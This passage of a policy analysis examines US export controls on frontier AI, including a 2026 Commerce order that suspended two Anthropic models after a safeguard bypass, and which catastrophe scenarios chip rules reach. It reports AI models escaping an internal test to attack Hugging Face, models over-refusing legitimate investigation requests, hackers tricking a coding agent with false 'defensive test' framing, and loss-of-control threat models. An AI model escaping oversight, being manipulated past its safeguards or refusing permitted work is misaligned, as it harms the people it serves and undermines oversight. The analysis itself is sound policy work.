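The Constitution also limits who may impose these measures. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Under Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which became the standard guide to presidential power, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

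Truman's position was weak partly because Congress had refused five years earlier to let presidents seize factories in labour disputes. A president who created an AI licence without a statute would be in the uncertain middle at best. That position would be worse if Congress had already voted down a licensing bill, though a bill that expired without a vote would be weaker evidence of what Congress wanted.

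An executive order that requires developers to report has a better chance of surviving in court than one that requires a licence, because the president can cite section 705 of the Defense Production Act, though its scope is disputed. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* concludes that existing powers cannot support a complete system for tracking and licensing models, so a licence imposed by executive order is doubtful even if Congress could lawfully create the same one. These limits on presidential power do not apply to the states, but state laws can still fail under the First or Fourth Amendment.

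### Foreigners abroad

The government can screen foreign customers more easily partly because many of them have no constitutional rights to assert. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The amendment protects "the people", which the majority took to mean those who belong to the national community or have developed enough of a connection with the United States. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result for the emails of a foreigner abroad, even though the government had collected them inside the United States.

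The Supreme Court distinguished between the speech rights of American and foreign groups in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020). Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court had ruled in 2013 that the government could not impose this condition on American groups, but in 2020 it allowed the condition for their legally separate foreign affiliates. The majority wrote that foreign citizens outside American territory do not have rights under the Constitution.

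Monitoring only foreign customers largely removes the customers' constitutional objections, but not those of the American compute provider. If the Commerce Department ordered a provider to hand over the training data of a company in Hangzhou, the company would have little basis for a Fourth Amendment claim, whereas a start-up in Ohio could argue that officials needed a warrant. If the order made the provider write software to break its own encryption, the provider would have the same First Amendment objection whether the customer was foreign or American.

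A Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary is an American corporation, and the 2020 decision does not take away its rights. *TikTok* suggests that the government can still treat the subsidiary differently if it shows that a foreign adversary controls it and explains why that is dangerous. The headquarters test depends on where the ultimate parent is based, so it could survive on that basis, but the government would have to defend the test in court, which it seldom has to do when applying it abroad.

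### Foreign nationals living in the United States

An Indian engineer who works at a laboratory in California has much stronger constitutional protections than a customer in Mumbai. Because the engineer lives in the United States, they would normally count among "the people" whom the Fourth Amendment protects. The Supreme Court said in 1945 that foreigners residing in the country have freedom of speech. The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process to any "person", including someone on a temporary visa.

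These rights still permit some unequal treatment. The Court has been strict with states that discriminate against foreign residents but lenient with the federal government, because Congress controls immigration and foreign affairs. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), it let Congress deny some Medicare benefits to foreigners who had not lived in the country for five years. The government could defend the deemed export rule on similar grounds, since the rule concerns sensitive technology and exempts permanent residents.

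The defence becomes weaker as the restriction widens. Requiring a licence before an engineer sees controlled chip designs is a limited burden tied to a specific technology. Barring every foreign resident from using a commercial AI model would affect students, doctors and journalists who have never seen any controlled technology. They could argue that the ban restricts their right to receive information, and their employers could make a similar argument about their own work. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) adds the statutory objection that using a model remotely may not be an export. A court would probably decide that question first, since judges usually avoid ruling on the Constitution when a statute can settle the case.

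## The June 2026 order: a nationality rule applied to an American developer

The ban Rozenshtein discussed lasted 18 days. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein notes that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

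### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was on general sale. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

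Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. After a series of tense calls with the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Dario Amodei a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. The letter's main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence to export either model, including by deemed export, to any country or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement took effect immediately, and the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

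Nationality is hard to check at that speed, partly because the legal category does not match citizenship. A French student in Boston on a temporary visa is a foreign person under the export regulations, but a French neighbour with permanent residence is not. Their internet addresses would place both in Boston. Companies incorporated abroad also count as foreign. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and that evening it withdrew both models from all users. Its older models stayed available.

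Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials in Washington on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing the company to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to an approved list of organisations. The list had more than 100 American companies and government agencies on it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

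The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Anthropic itself announced more detailed commitments to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing.

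### A letter written for particular buyers

BIS usually publishes changes to its rules. It can also privately notify a single company that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow without one, with immediate effect. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They normally concern specific customers, and public restrictions often follow. A letter might tell a manufacturer that it needs a licence to supply a particular Chinese factory. The June letter named two products but no customer, and applied to foreign persons everywhere.

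Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for extending the requirement to every foreign person in every country. The letter put British hospitals under the same licence requirement as a Chinese intelligence agency. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that the hospitals had been testing the model when the Americans switched it off.

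The other power, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the act's consultation and public notice process for such technologies.

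S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter. This lets BIS act quickly when a dangerous product is already on sale, but it also means that one department can withdraw a product used by millions before anyone outside that department has checked its reasoning.

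### Whether using a model is an export

The letter could bind Anthropic only if Claude was an item that export law controls and letting a foreigner use Claude counted as exporting it. Both claims are new. Under the regulations, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any such item.

Model weights would be the easiest part to control, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends Claude a prompt and receives a reply. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

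Under export rules for software, giving source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code, the translated version that a computer runs, is not. This is true even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from object code. Someone who uses Claude receives less than object code, because the program stays with Anthropic.

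Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory might gain some of the model's capabilities by training on enough of Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. This argument has some force for restricting a customer who sends millions of prompts through false accounts, but much less for restricting a Canadian accountant who asks a few questions a day, and the letter covered both.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. An answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might qualify if the regulations covered the tool. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. Whether the filters worked was the point in dispute between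 Anthropic and the government.

The government's past positions also count against it. Mayer Brown notes that the BIS opinions that put remote use outside export controls were still on the agency's website at the end of June. If BIS already had the power to control remote use, the House would have had little reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act, and BIS would have had less need to base its November rule on the chips.

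Export lawyers disagree about the order. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's case: export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is just the kind of civilian product with military uses that they exist to govern. This is a good reason for Congress to give BIS the power, but it doesn't establish that a reply to a prompt releases the technology that produced it.

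The critics have the better reading of the rules, but no court has confirmed it. Legion, which makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to decide, and the case does not appear to have produced a ruling. BIS could therefore send a similar letter to another developer and rely on the same theory. Under that theory, according to Tech Policy Press, an export could take place even when the model and its user are both in the United States.

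### How dangerous was the flaw?

The two sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, but disagree about what that allowed an attacker to do. David Sacks, defending the administration on social media, said that the bypass gave access to abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos, and compared the result to a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours to cooperate.

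Officials also had a more traditional worry about Chinese access. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Semafor later reported concern that a partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when discussing the controls. If one partner was the problem, an ordinary is-informed letter about that partner would have addressed it without affecting other customers.

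In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaw narrow. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the weaknesses the model found were minor and already known. After two weeks of testing, it reported that several less capable models, including a Chinese one and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. Nearly 80 security specialists wrote to the government in support of Anthropic, arguing that the shutdown took good tools away from defenders and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

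Anthropic's claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing comparable. Kessler told the House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same department, was responsible for such assessments. But Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Outsiders cannot confirm this unless the researchers' report becomes public.

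The government's complaint about the refusal is harder to dismiss. A fix was possible, since within about two weeks Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although the filter made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had also spent months warning people about Mythos's hacking abilities, so officials had some reason to take a gap in the safeguards seriously. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that a government will eventually believe a company that calls its product a munition often enough.

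Critics also suspected retaliation, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the terms on which the military could use Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, saying it proved the Pentagon was right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) later called the government's record for the Pentagon's blacklisting "slim", but that case did not concern the export letter. The administration did not leave Anthropic's competitors alone either, which weakens the suspicion, although it treated OpenAI more gently.

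Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found either motive absurd. He pointed out that the same administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while barring Britain from using the best American models.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent customers' names to the government, which responded.

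The limits applied regardless of nationality, so an American company outside the group had to wait just as a foreign one did. OpenAI said the model had not reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework, and in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to this kind of access process becoming "the long-term default". It accepted the limits because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

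That release came on 9 July. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and praised the government's technical ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The public does not know what most of those changes were, or whether they made the model safer.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the review process in the June executive order. The letter to Anthropic can therefore influence other developers even if BIS never sends another. Critics in Roytburg and Nolan's article call the result an improvised or backdoor licensing system, with no published criteria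 and no appeal.

### Whom the order affected

The letter mostly harmed people it did not mention. The table compares what the letter required for each of five kinds of user with what happened to them.

| User | Did Anthropic need a licence? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American customer in Ohio | No | Lost both models |
| French permanent resident in Boston | No | Lost both models |
| Customer in Britain | Yes | Lost both models |
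| Canadian engineer at Anthropic on a work visa | Yes | Licence requirement ended on 26 June for Mythos 5 and 30 June for Fable 5 |
| American engineer at Anthropic | No | The letter placed no limit on internal use |

A rule about foreigners can take an American product off the American market as long as the developer cannot tell its foreign users from its American ones. That effect may not last. Once a developer can check nationality quickly, it could respond to the next letter by cutting off only its foreign customers. The government's power to stop an unsafe model would then no longer protect people in the United States.

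Even in June the order did not stop work inside Anthropic. Its American staff could lawfully go on using both models for research, and the company could go on training others. Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it would not have covered a stronger model that Anthropic kept for internal use. The order also shut out foreign researchers who might have helped repair the safeguards, a problem Rozenshtein foresaw. Ball speculated that some people who fear advanced AI might welcome the order because it could slow development. But it interrupted sales for 18 days, which does little to slow a company that can keep its chips running.

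A licence requirement for foreign users would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face the following month, because the attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test, with no customer involved. In a letter of 3 August, five senators wrote that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too many of its requests (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). More cautious filters, which were Anthropic's solution in June, can make that problem worse.

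Lutnick's letters also gave other developers no test for judging their own models. In the first, he gave no technical reason for the restriction, and he withdrew it after BIS reassessed the "diversion risks", which concern who might get hold of a model. He did not say how hard a safeguard must be to defeat, or whether a model that deceives its own developer would be a reason to act. The House members had asked whether officials judged every model by the same standard and what would get a restriction lifted. The department does not appear to have published such criteria.

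Anthropic has since proposed a partial standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each way around a model's safeguards on four criteria: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the June flaw would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. With a published scale like this, the two sides could have argued about the flaw's severity instead of each other's motives. The proposal covers only misuse by customers, so a regulator would need other measures for a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

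In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said officials should be able to stop unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The five senators also asked for a statute. Until Congress passes one, the government's quickest available power depends on whether a model's users are foreign, even though the people best placed to misuse a model before its release may all be American.

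## Which catastrophic scenarios the foreign-focused rules reach

The order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, but the rules on chips are still in force. They limit the sale and rental of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and the other listed countries. Four questions help to show whether a rule like this could prevent a particular catastrophe:

1. Does the rule cover whoever would cause it?
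2. Would they need advanced chips, the resource the rule controls?
3. Would they need more than the rule allows? A data centre abroad, for example, can rent up to 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence.
4. If the rule blocked them, could they get there another way?

A rule can prevent a catastrophe outright only if it covers the actor, the actor needs more chips than the rule allows, and the actor has no other route. None of the nine scenarios below meets all three conditions. If the other route is slower or more expensive, the rule can still delay the catastrophe.

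| Scenario | Covers the actor? | Needs advanced chips? | Needs more than the limit? | Another way? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state's military AI | Yes | Yes, for large models | Yes, for large models | Smuggled, licensed or Chinese-made chips | Reached directly, as a delay |
| A foreign state's cyber campaign | Yes, for listed countries | Few or none | No | American or open-weight models | Mostly not reached |
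| Foreign terrorists renting compute | Rarely | Few or none | No | Open-weight models on ordinary hardware | Not reached |
| A domestic extremist using a released model | No | Few or none | No | Not needed | Not reached |
| Theft of weights from an American lab | Only a thief from a listed country | A few, to run the model | Only for large-scale use | Small rentals | Not reached |
| Loss of control in an American lab | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Only if developers use the lead for caution |
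| Loss of control in a Chinese lab | Yes | Yes | Yes | As for military AI | Reached directly, as a delay; possibly made worse |
| Seizure of power at home | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Not reached; possibly made worse |
| An accident caused by racing | Only Chinese developers | Yes | Yes | As for military AI | Only if developers use the lead for caution; possibly made worse |

### Rival governments

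The rules work best against military AI, because a large model takes many chips to train and many more to run for an army. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that Chinese labs have built strong models despite the limits on chip exports, but may struggle to run them for large numbers of users. A few chips are enough to help one analyst write reports, but analysing live video from thousands of drones would take far more.

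It is doubtful that the rules block other routes to military AI. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that American firms may not sell to China, and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres. The November rule now covers those data centres, but Chinese companies can still smuggle chips, buy H200s under licence or rent computing power in the United States. The rules therefore delay large military systems but barely affect small ones, such as a model that recognises vehicles from a drone, which needs so few chips that no practical limit would stop it.

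Hackers may be able to run a cyber campaign without buying any chips. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers built their system around Anthropic's coding agent and falsely presented the attacks to it as tests of companies' defences. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and the hackers got into a few of them. Because they used a commercial service, BIS had no chip sale to refuse.

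Hackers who expect an American company to cut them off can download an open-weight model instead. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold one copy with some memory left over. A data centre could rent a Chinese customer enough H100s to hold 47 copies without needing a licence.

The rules matter more when the hackers want an ability that no available model has. If only an unreleased American model could break into a hardened network, the Chinese government would have to wait for a Chinese company to train a comparable one, and chip controls could lengthen that wait. That is why the table's entry for cyber campaigns includes the word "mostly."

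### Terrorists, extremists and thieves

BIS designed the headquarters test for companies. A terrorist group has no registered head office, and a front company in Portugal would appear to be Portuguese. Sanctions and laws against supporting terrorism forbid providers to knowingly serve such a group, but a provider has to recognise the group first. Under the January rule in the Federal Register, exporters selling H200s to China must supply a list of remote users, but the front company would not appear on it because the list covers only eight countries, and Portugal is not one of them.

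A group planning a disinformation or fraud campaign may not need to rent computing power. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, deepfakes and targeted phishing. Puri based the size of each campaign on a real case, such as the automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum, and measured the work on an Nvidia V100, an older chip that the export rules do not restrict. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of the campaigns.

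Lowering the limit would not solve this problem. Puri also measured ordinary uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing calls, and found that each needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore block these uses too. The campaigns are much less serious than a biological attack, however, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry them out. A model good enough to guide a weapon-maker may need more hardware, though still far less than a frontier training run.

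Whether chip export controls hinder a domestic extremist depends partly on who made the model the extremist uses. The controls may have delayed a Chinese model, but they did not affect the development of an American one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight releases, notes that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. This matters because Chinese developers' safeguards are often weaker. Anthropic cites an April 2026 assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American models did.

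Controls on China would give defenders extra time only if American companies also kept comparable weights private, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports open-weight releases. Even so, the table's "not reached" slightly understates the controls' effect on an attack that requires a future Chinese model.

The number of chips needed to run stolen weights depends on what the thief wants to do. An intelligence agency can run a few copies for hacking without coming near the limit set by the controls. To automate AI research, it would want thousands of copies, so the controls would slow it down.

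The controls may also make theft more attractive, because a stolen model is worth more to a government whose own companies cannot train one. There is no public evidence that this has led to a theft of frontier weights. Preventing such a theft depends on the American lab's security. Stopping a major state requires more than the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even that level.

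### Losing control of a model

Chip licensing rules aimed at foreign buyers would not stop an American lab from losing control of its own model. They could help only by keeping China far enough behind that American developers could slow down.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a mathematical model of the American–Chinese race, calculates how long such a slowdown could last. In this model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down too. If the gap is *G*, the follower's research closes an amount *a* each month, and copying closes a share *δ* of whatever gap remains, the follower catches up after this many months:

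(1 ÷ *δ*) × ln(1 + *δG* ÷ *a*)

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind the leader and gains 3.4 points a month from research and, at first, 13.2 from copying. At that initial rate, it is about six months behind (100 ÷ 16.6). But if the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it gains less from copying each month.

This is more encouraging than the months of lead alone, but it depends on how much China copies. Gan took the 12-month figure from a judgement by the AI Futures Project and inferred from it that copying must account for about 80 per cent of the follower's progress. If Chinese companies made all their progress through their own research, a six-month lead would allow a pause of about six months.

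Gan then compared ways of lengthening the pause in a scenario where the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. The figures for each option assume that the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead and continues its safety research.

| Change | Longest pause | Chance of catastrophe worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.4 months | 24% |
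| Halve the rate of copying | 15.2 months | 18% |

Slower growth in research capacity represents tighter chip controls, and slower copying represents better security for American research. The percentages are illustrative because Gan chose the level of danger in the scenario, but the comparison is still useful. Chip controls add a few weeks to the pause, security adds about three months, and most of the reduction in risk comes from the pause itself.

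Some kinds of caution could backfire. Gan tested a monthly limit on risk, which would slow American developers most when their models were most dangerous. The limit reduced the risk from American AI from 75 to 65 per cent but raised the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because an unrestrained follower had time to catch up at a dangerous stage. Giving safety research a larger fixed share of compute throughout worked much better. A government that wants to use its lead must therefore consider when to slow down as well as how much.

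The rules cover a Chinese lab that might lose control of its model, and they delay when it could build a dangerous one. It is less clear whether the delay makes the world safer, though it helps if safety methods improve in the meantime and Chinese developers adopt them.

Falling behind could also make those developers careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found this effect in a short, simplified race between two players. The evidence is weak because the players risked only their own losses, whereas a lab that loses control of its AI endangers everyone. The paper also warns against reading its round-by-round results as cause and effect. It still identifies a real problem for chip controls, which are meant to keep Chinese developers behind.

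Anthropic emphasises the opposite danger, that companies in both countries will skip precautions when neither country is ahead. Both claims can be true, because a larger gap could let American developers slow down while Chinese ones hurry. The gap would then reduce total risk if the Americans reached the most dangerous capabilities first and used the extra time well, and increase it if they did not slow down.

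Accidents caused by racing involve the same trade-off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would divert time and money from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. Officials might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Chip controls reduce only the pressure from foreign competitors, and Chinese leaders may see them as proof that a race is under way.

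### Seizing power at home

The rules do not cover an American executive or president who uses AI to seize power, and people disagree about whether the rules make this more likely. dsj, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people worried about AI risk may be making authoritarian rule more likely by supporting draconian controls over the resources AI needs, especially while democracies are weakening.

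That argument applies more strongly to a domestic licensing system than to export controls, which give officials little power over chips that stay in the United States. But if the controls succeeded completely, only American companies would have the best AI, and a group that captured one or two of them would face fewer foreign rivals with comparable systems. The added risk is probably small, because a strong Chinese competitor might not protect American democracy anyway. It would be larger if the American lead were several years.

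### Counting chips everywhere

The table treats the controls as a way to keep chips from particular countries. Some researchers also see them as the beginnings of a system for verifying an international agreement. If inspectors knew where every advanced chip was, the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping to a limit on AI training.

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can spread training across many sites. Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, and later the chips might report their own location. To check where a chip is, a server would send it a message and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it, since the signal travels both ways.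 It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not Beijing. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key.

Export enforcement already gives a reason to build this. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act, which was going through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify where their chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that current controls rely on checking who uses a chip after its sale, detecting diversion through other countries and stopping restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power, but include no technical means for any of these.

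Belfield proposes building an international system in stages, with first a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then records of each change of owner with random audits, and finally security features in the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a treaty could start from the American definition of a controlled chip, though the thresholds would need to change.

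Counting only exported chips would not be enough, because it would miss the H100s in American labs, and China would have little reason to accept inspections while those went uncounted. Barnett describes a regime that would move all large groups of chips in participating countries, including the United States, into monitored data centres. It would reach both loss-of-control scenarios and reduce the danger from racing. It might make a secret project to seize power harder to hide, although counting chips cannot reveal a hidden loyalty in a model. It would do little to stop an extremist, or a thief with a few servers.

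Export controls could help or hinder such an agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue that the controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But the controls also create a market for smuggled chips, which inspectors would struggle to trace. Barnett warns that governments expecting a limit might stockpile chips or refuse inspectors access to military sites.

Gan's model includes another reason to keep a gap in computing power. Both countries continue to acquire chips during an agreed pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's main example, a follower would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would therefore find it before the follower caught up if the cheating began at the start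 of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. On those figures, chip controls would give inspectors more time but could not make a pause last indefinitely. Under Gan's assumed costs and benefits, both governments would find the monitoring worthwhile for about 19 months, or 32 if it cost half as much. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause. Gan's values are illustrative, but they imply that a long agreement would need cheaper monitoring or limits on new chips as well as on training.

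A verified joint pause can last longer than one by the United States alone, because neither country falls behind. Gan estimates that a two-year joint pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent if the danger ended when the first country safely reached the most advanced stage. If the other country then had to go through the same dangerous stage, the chance would be 79 per cent. An agreement therefore needs to specify what both countries do when it ends.

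### A gap of a few months or two years

The measured gap between American and Chinese models is a few months. Anthropic cites a study estimating that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much AI compute as China. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, that advantage would amount to a lead of about 26 months. The lead would be about a year at a factor of ten and about seven months at a factor of 60. A two-year gap is therefore possible only if algorithms improve relatively slowly and Chinese companies cannot copy much.

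| Scenario | Gap of a few months | Gap of two years |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state's military AI | Reached, but with little delay | Reached, with time to build defences |
| A foreign state's cyber campaign | Mostly not reached | Partly reached, if hackers need the newest abilities |
| Foreign terrorists or a domestic extremist | Not reached | Partly reached, if American companies withhold comparable weights |
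| Theft of weights | Not reached | Not reached; the incentive to steal is greater |
| Loss of control in an American lab | Room for a short joint pause | Room for a pause of two years or more |
| Loss of control in a Chinese lab | Little delay | Longer delay, but possibly more haste |
| Seizure of power at home | Not reached | More likely to be made worse |
| An accident caused by racing | Possibly made worse | Less pressure from China; the same competition at home |

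A larger gap between American and Chinese models affects misuse more than the other catastrophic scenarios. If the gap is a few months, a dangerous capability that appears in a closed American model may soon be available in a Chinese one that anyone can download. A two-year gap would give hospitals and power companies time to fix the flaws that the capability exposed. Weights that have already been released would remain available, so the gap would protect only against new capabilities.

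For loss of control, the length of a US lead over China matters less than who decides how to use it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts safety strategies by how much political support they need and how much time they provide. With a lead of two to nine months, the leading company would have to do the safety work itself, quickly and perhaps crudely. With one to three years, the US government would secure the lead and use it for a focused safety effort. Greenblatt's most ambitious plan would take ten years and need strong international cooperation, which no plausible lead over China could replace.

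Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a large lead. They suggest that strong export controls and very strong security for model weights might make an international agreement unnecessary for a while, because the US government could control frontier development through domestic regulation. On that view, the controls could help address the loss-of-control scenario in an American lab, but only alongside domestic rules that the United States now lacks.

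The value of any gap also depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* discusses an argument by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. They favour the tightest enforceable controls if AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, because rivals could not quickly imitate it. If progress levels off, a two-year delay is worth much less and the case for loosening the controls is stronger.
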